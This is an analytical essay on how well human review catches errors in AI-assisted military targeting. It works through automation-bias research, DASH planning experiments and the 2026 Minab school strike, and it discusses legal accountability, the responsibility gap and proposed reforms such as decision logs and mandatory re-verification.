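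An investigation in the NZ Herald contradicts part of the reply, describing Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scores, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. But the West Point study, citing Washington Post reporting, argues that the story about officers having only seconds was probably wrong. It says that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

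Even if the 20-second approvals happened, they may not be evidence of automation bias. According to +972, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the underlying intelligence. An officer who skipped the check would then have been following policy, and training officers to question software would do little good unless the policy changed too.

A longer check might not have helped much either if the records were poor. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who compares a recommendation with the same faulty record will usually confirm it. An old record apparently also led to the American strike on the school in Minab.

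### Checking 6,000 plans

In the DASH-2 experiment, two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check 6,000 of them, so a headquarters would need 100 officers to keep up with one tool. RUSI's researchers warn that when people and machines work at such different speeds, the technology may drive the decisions.

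The number of bad plans among the 6,000 depends on the tool. If 70 percent were valid, as with one company's tool in DASH-2, 1,800 would be bad. If the fix Col. John Ohlund described had raised that rate to 90 percent, 600 would be bad. At 97 percent, the rate for the best DASH-3 tool, 180 would be bad. These rates come from different tools and tests, and the DASH-2 tools only chose weapons, so no tool is known to have produced 6,000 plans at any of them.

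In practice, nobody would check all 6,000 solutions. They covered only about 20 problems, and an officer could check the top three for each in an hour. Of those 60, about 18 would be bad if 70 percent of solutions were valid, and about two if 97 percent were. Even at the 70 percent rate, all three would be bad for only about one problem in 37 if the failures were unrelated. But failures often have a common cause. A tool that ignores cloud, for example, might put three heat-seeking weapons at the top of the same list, and cloud could make all three fail.

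Such errors are subtle, and officers may become less careful as the tools improve. The West Point study cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad plans from a tool that is 90 percent accurate, but only 20 percent of those from a tool that is 97 percent accurate. If each tool produced 6,000 plans, the reviewer would miss 120 bad ones from the less accurate tool and 144 from the more accurate one.

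First Lt. Ashley Nguyen's growing trust in the tools during DASH-3 may have been sensible, but the Air Force hasn't reported whether she and her colleagues got better or worse at finding the tools' mistakes.

A reviewer who stays alert can cause a different problem by rejecting good plans. Suppose a reviewer judges 80 percent of plans correctly, whether they are good or bad. For 6,000 plans, the results would be as follows:

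| Share of plans that are valid | Bad plans | Bad plans approved | Good plans rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1,800 | 360 | 840 | 37 percent |
| 90 percent | 600 | 120 | 1,080 | 69 percent |
| 97 percent | 180 | 36 | 1,164 | 89 percent |

With the best tool, the reviewer rejects about eight good plans for every bad one, because there are so few bad plans to find. The check still has some value, since it cuts the number of bad plans that get through from 180 to 36.

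That is worthwhile if the tool can produce another plan in seconds, because losing eight good plans matters less than sending a crew on a mission that can't work. But suppose the staff replace each rejected plan with one of their own and do no better than the people in DASH-3, whose plans were viable 48 percent of the time. About 680 of the 1,308 replacements would fail. With the 36 bad plans that the reviewer approved, the total would be 716 failed plans, about four times as many as if nobody had checked the plans.

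### When a human check helps

Research outside the armed forces suggests that this danger is real. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

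When people performed better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI performed better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with its advice 90 percent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. The people judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they overruled it at the wrong times.

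Going by the DASH-3 scores, the crews were more like the people judging hotel reviews. If the same crews had reviewed the best tool's plans for viability, they might well have lowered the tool's score, while specialists working with familiar data might have raised it.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The researchers also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work.

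In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review included only three experiments with a planned division of work, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance. In both reviews, results varied so much between experiments that the averages can't predict how a particular headquarters would do.

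Still, dividing the work between software and officers makes sense for military plans. Software can check the fuel, the timing and whether a weapon's sensor will work in the forecast weather. An officer can concentrate on what the data leave out, such as a squadron too tired to fly or a convoy that matters more than the ship. The officer is probably better than the tool on those points, and in the 2024 review a human check helped when the human was better than the tool.

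### What might improve the checks

Training is the usual recommendation, and the West Point results are encouraging, although they can't show that training was the cause. The nine-country experiment gives some reason to worry that a one-hour introduction could do harm, because a little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend standards that users must meet before they operate a system, because misunderstandings by users contributed to many of the accidents they studied. For a planning tool, the standard could require users to spot its known errors, such as choosing a heat-seeking weapon in cloudy weather.

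There is less evidence that it helps to show users how confident the software is or why it made a recommendation. Neither made a significant difference on average in the 2024 review. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more when the AI's advice came with an explanation, but that doesn't mean they got better at catching its mistakes. If an AI is usually right, an explanation can improve people's results by persuading them to accept more of its advice. The extra detail in the Israeli experiment may have worked the same way.

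Assurances that a tool is reliable can also mislead its users. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested, compared with 4.6 percent otherwise. The researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. A tool should not display a 90 percent chance of success until tests have shown that about nine in ten plans with that rating work.

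A headquarters could also secretly plant bad plans among those that officers review and count how many they catch. None of these experiments tested this as a remedy, though Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people may stay more alert if they meet mistakes more often. The count would at least help estimate how often officers miss errors. If an officer caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 89 percent. The organisers would have to make the planted errors as subtle as the tool's own and remove every planted plan before anyone could carry it out.

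Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a tool produces 6,000 plans, of which 97 percent are good and 180 are bad, and each of two reviewers judges 80 percent of plans correctly, with unrelated mistakes. If either can reject a plan, only about seven bad plans get through, but the reviewers also reject about 2,095 good ones. If both must agree to reject a plan, they reject only about 233 good ones but let about 65 bad ones through. Two officers looking at the same screen will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller. A second reviewer would add more by using a different source, for example by phoning the squadron to ask whether its crews can fly.

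Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to work on a problem before consulting a model. Officers who did this would commit to an answer first, as the cadets did. That takes time, so it suits a decision about tomorrow's operation better than one about a launcher that will leave within the hour. CSET recommends that units appoint an officer to record the software's flaws and its users' mistakes. If the record also included good plans that reviewers had rejected, a commander could see whether the checks were too loose or too strict.

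All of these remedies require officers who can still plan. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off, the crew stalled the aircraft and didn't recover. Some analysts thought years of relying on automation had weakened the pilots' skills. But the crew also faced a confusing series of alarms, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to lost skill.

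There is even less evidence about military planners. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders keep written records of their reasoning, face deliberate challenges to it, and be able to work without the software, but they don't present these measures as tested. The 2026 analysis doesn't establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

A headquarters could measure how much skill at planning by hand its crews lose after they receive the tool. Each crew would plan one problem by hand before receiving it and a similar problem by hand every three months afterwards. Outside officers would score the plans without knowing when they were written. Some crews would practise without the tool every week and others once a quarter. If only the quarterly group's scores fell, the commander would know roughly how much practice the staff needed.

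## Who answers for a strike that AI helped to plan

When the checks on a plan fail and a strike kills civilians, somebody should answer for it. There are at least five ways to hold a person, company or government to account, with different standards of proof. A government may owe compensation for a strike even if no officer committed a crime.

### Five kinds of accountability

A commander's own criminal liability is the hardest to establish. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that a serious violation of the laws of war is a war crime only if the person acted deliberately or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. A commander who carelessly but honestly believes that a school is a barracks has been negligent, which usually isn't enough for a war crime. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court generally requires intent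 and knowledge, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A program can't commit a crime, and an analyst who makes an honest mistake hasn't committed one, so a commander who accepts bad advice from either isn't liable under this doctrine. It could apply if staff officers knowingly put hospitals on a target list and the commander ignored reports of it.

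A state answers for what its armed forces do, including their mistakes, even if no individual is found guilty. Human Rights Watch writes that a government whose forces violate the laws of war must make full reparation, investigate, and prosecute where appropriate.

Military discipline ranges from a reprimand to a court martial for dereliction of duty, and it can apply to ordinary carelessness. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two American strikes in Afghanistan. An October 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military disciplined 16 people for the first strike but prosecuted none of them, and it punished nobody for the second.

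A supplier may owe money if its product was defective or didn't meet the terms of its contract. American law protects military suppliers from many such claims when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of. Courts have also dismissed suits that arose from combat. Foreign victims would therefore be unlikely to win a suit against a software company, although the government could still demand repairs or end the contract.

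### The duty to verify a target

Most of these routes depend on a duty in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch treats the duty as customary law, which binds every state. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

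"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Officers who find a launcher about to fire may have a minute to study the drone's video, while officers attacking a building that has been on a target list for years could have ordered a new satellite picture. Lawyers judge both groups by the information reasonably available at the time, so some tragic mistakes are lawful. But even an honest mistake can breach the duty if somebody skipped a practicable check that would have caught it.

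Staff normally corroborate a target with other intelligence, then assess it and the civilians nearby in as close to real time as possible, according to a description quoted in The Intercept (2026).

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during lessons. According to Just Security, other buildings on the same block belonged to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and were lawful targets.

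Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's total as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Iranian authorities had earlier reported at least 175, a figure Human Rights Watch repeated, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. The prosecutor's count is probably among the more reliable, because it includes a breakdown of who the victims were.

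The school building had once been part of the naval compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances separated it from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. But CENTCOM took the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still treated the building as military.

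An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. People reviewed the building several times without correcting its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

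The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the playground was already visible from above, so the age of the images can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at the images closely, or people trusted the database's label more than what they saw.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), an article on the law site Opinio Juris, recounts a former target analyst's testimony in a Sky documentary. The analyst said that the Defense Intelligence Agency was supposed to revalidate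 developed targets every three to five years but let many lapse, and that its leaders accepted this.

The Pentagon had also dismantled most of its civilian-harm units before the war. Erfan reports that CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

### The unpublished report and the UN finding

The United States hasn't published a final report on the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. An initial internal inquiry found in early March that American forces were probably responsible, and a full investigation followed. Adm. Brad Cooper of CENTCOM said on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe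 of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

According to Crust News, an outlet openly hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported on October 15 that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November 3 elections. As of early December, it does not appear to be public.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike, failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and said the United States had acted recklessly (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

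Anzalone also writes that the United States intentionally targeted a school. The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at that building, which is different from concluding that anyone knew there were children inside. Its finding isn't legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds," is much lower than a criminal court's. Recklessness by a state also doesn't establish which officer knew what. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. American officials hadn't answered the mission's requests for information, so the mission reached its conclusions without their account.

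### What is known about AI's part

No public evidence shows that an AI system mistook the school for a base. The wrong label was years older than the language models in Maven. Investigators did examine whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times (2026).

Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a March Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation said that people had caused the error. By September, officials involved in the unreleased review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. These two accounts are compatible, because relying too much on software is also a human error. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, goes further than the findings listed beneath it.

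According to Erfan's summary, staff relied too heavily on Maven. They used it to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some people at CENTCOM expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It didn't flag any for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that people missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the company was obliged to provide one before the accident.

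CNN's sources described a platform with warnings that officials ignored, while Bloomberg's described software that gave no warning. The sources may have meant different programs. Officials who ignored a warning would be much closer to recklessness than officials who failed to notice that the software gave none.

It is still unknown whether any AI put the school on the list or moved it up the ranking, or whether an alert appeared for that building. It is also unknown who approved the attack and what that person saw. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether CENTCOM used target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target.

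### Whether AI made the database error worse

Crootof's title states one side of the dispute, that the Pentagon, not AI, deserves the blame. A good deal of evidence supports this. The label was wrong, the correction was in another program, and the people who might have connected the two had lost their jobs or skipped the check. The 2015 strike on the medical facility also came two years before Project Maven began.

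Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but they argue that it carried the fault into operations faster and gave people less chance to find it. A platform such as Maven can display an old record in the same way as fresh data, which makes its age easier to miss. It also produces targets faster, so staff have less time for each and tend to approve what they see. Woodcock and Dorsey call the delays that AI removes "friction", and think that people raise doubts and make legal assessments during them.

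This is hard to apply to Minab, mainly because the record had been wrong for about nine years, and for most of that time nobody was in a hurry. Several reviews that did not involve a fast targeting system failed to correct it. Speed mattered only if a slower final check would have caught the error.

Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with a current satellite image. Checking 1,000 first-day targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. CENTCOM could probably have found that time during the month when American forces moved into the region, unless the list was still changing at the last minute. On these assumptions, the check was still possible with the software in use, and leaving it out was a decision about staff and priorities.

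Woodcock and Dorsey could reply that the software made such a long list practical. If planners without it could have prepared only 200 targets, and one record in 200 was a civilian building with an old military label, the shorter list would have contained about one such building and the longer list about five. AI would have increased the number of mistakes, even though each came from an outdated label. Woodcock and Dorsey put the pace at roughly 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. CENTCOM's count is only about 2,000 targets in total, but the argument requires only that the pace was high.

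They also make a legal argument that doesn't depend on Minab. If armed forces get used to approving targets in minutes, officers and lawyers may start to judge "feasible" precautions by that pace and see an hour-long check as unreasonable. An armed force could then excuse skipping a check by citing a tempo it chose itself. That excuse may be fair when the enemy is about to fire, but it is weak when the target is a building, because a building can't move and there is time to check.

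### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI could cause deaths for which nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias made the general argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns can act on rules that nobody wrote, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control it.
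3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He adds the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and argues that nobody can be when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmers couldn't foresee which targets the weapon would select, and may have warned the buyer about this. The commander couldn't control the selection. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

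The usual reply is that somebody always chose to field the system and somebody chose to rely on it. On this view, Matthias's first premise is false because people answer for risks they can't control in detail. An officer who fires inaccurate rockets at a position beside a hospital can't predict where any one rocket will land, but is responsible for firing them there. Similarly, a commander who uses a learning system needs to know how often it fails, in what conditions and with what results, but doesn't need to predict each failure.

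The reply works less well when everyone took proper care than when the risk was unreasonable. Suppose an armed force tests a system thoroughly, finds that it makes fewer fatal mistakes than its officers do, and checks its output, but the system still causes one wrongful attack. It seems unfair to punish the person who chose to use the system, because that was a good choice. Careful human staffs also cause deaths for which nobody deserves punishment. The state can still pay compensation.

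Sparrow's argument is also about weapons that pick their own targets, whereas a person still approves the attack when a planning tool is used. The more likely problem with these tools is an older one that philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and each can blame someone else. At Minab, those people included the managers of the database, the officials who cut the civilian-harm team, the staff who prepared the target and whoever approved it. Each person's conduct may have fallen short of a crime, but the result was one of the worst American targeting errors in decades.

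### A clinic in the wrong place

A hypothetical case can test both arguments. A launcher is parked beside a clinic, and the rules of engagement forbid a strike there. A contractor has prepared the list of protected sites for a planning tool, much as the winning company in DASH-3 prepared its data. The clinic's latitude in the original list is 31 degrees 8.5 minutes, or 31.142 degrees, because a minute is a sixtieth of a degree. The contractor's program wrongly converts this to 31.085 degrees, which places the clinic about 6.3 kilometres too far south on the tool's map. The tool reports no protected site near the launcher and drafts a strike plan. The commander approves it after eight seconds, and the bomb kills 12 patients.

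Whether the commander was wrong to approve the strike in eight seconds depends on the circumstances. If the launcher was about to fire at a city, there may have been no time for more. If a staff officer had just spent 20 minutes on the target and reported it clear, a quick approval was reasonable. But suppose nobody had checked, the launcher was going to stay for another 40 minutes, and the drone's video showed a red crescent on the clinic's roof. Then the commander could feasibly have spent two minutes checking, and broke the duty to verify by not doing so. That is probably enough for discipline. A war-crimes charge would also need evidence of recklessness, for example that the commander knew the tool had misplaced protected sites before.

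Two staff officers were supposed to compare every plan with the video. If headquarters sent them 20 plans an hour, each officer had six minutes per plan and little excuse for missing the crescent. If it sent them 240, each had 30 seconds, and whoever set that workload deserves more of the blame. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and missing the crescent wasn't one. It could arise if one of the officers saw the crescent and knowingly let the attack go ahead, and the commander then covered it up.

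The contractor's programmer made a careless mistake but had no say over the strike. The company can't easily claim that its product met the specifications, since the government presumably asked for correct coordinates. But a court might still dismiss a suit by the patients' families because the deaths occurred in combat. The company's position would be much worse if it had found the error and concealed it.

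The programme office, which bought the software and accepted it for use, could have prevented this with a simple check. If the list had 400 protected sites, 20 of them in the format that the program misreads, comparing a random 50 with the original list would have had about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one misplaced site. The office chose to field the tool without that test, so it bears a good deal of the responsibility. It is also the furthest from the strike, and the least likely to be examined in an investigation that begins with the pilot and the commander. The United States would be responsible to the families in any case, and couldn't excuse itself by blaming a supplier.

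Matthias's second premise is false here because the error was ordinary and easy to find. The reply is right that people made choices at every stage. Even so, the commander might get a reprimand, the contractor might issue a software update, and the programme office might face no consequences. The families could then reasonably feel that nobody had answered for the deaths.

Matthias's argument would be stronger if the contractor had made no mistake and a learned model that had passed thousands of tests had dropped the clinic from the map for reasons nobody could explain. The contractor and the programme office might then be blameless, but the commander could still have looked at the video. Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends a lot on whether the armed force gives the commander the time and the images to check.

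### Proposed reforms

A decision log would make it easier to trace responsibility in a case like this. For every target, the system would save the records and images behind it, their dates, the alerts and options on the screen, the software version, and the name of each person who approved or changed something. A log of the Minab strike could show whether an alert appeared and who dismissed it, so investigators wouldn't have to reconstruct this from interviews months later. A log can't show what an officer was thinking, or whether the officer read a page that was open. It also helps the public only if someone outside the chain of command can see it.

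Other proposals would make verification harder to skip. The Decoder reports that some targeting specialists want software to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If it flagged 5 percent of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, people would have 650 to review. At half an hour each, that would take 325 hours, or less than nine hours of work a day over the 38-day campaign. An enemy could label a base as a school on a public map, so the software should flag targets for review rather than remove them automatically.

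If CNN's sources are right, another alert might not have helped at Minab, because officials were already ignoring existing alerts. A stricter rule would block any target whose record is overdue for review until a named officer has compared the record with a recent image and signed for it. Commanders would need a way to override the block in an emergency, and the log should record their reasons. The Pentagon could also make target vetting compulsory for buildings and other fixed targets.

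Civilian-harm review needs people, and CENTCOM had only one specialist left. To review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, that person would have had 86 seconds for each, without sleep. Even the former team of ten, working around the clock, would have had about 14 minutes for each, so it would have had to start before the war or concentrate on the riskiest targets. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that senior commanders had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-harm programme, and that by August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department has meanwhile developed an AI assistant to speed up the work and scrapped a database of records. An assistant could help one person search more records,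 but if it draws on the same database as the targeting software, it may repeat the same mistake.

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues for a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. But stopping all AI-assisted targeting in the middle of a war could endanger the country's own forces, and an enemy might stage an incident to trigger a pause. A narrower rule would suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, it would have suspended strikes on the remaining fixed targets with equally old records, and analysts could have rechecked those targets while attacks on others continued.

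The rule would also need a deadline for publishing the findings. If the Pentagon had been required to release at least a summary within 180 days, the Minab report would have been due on August 27.
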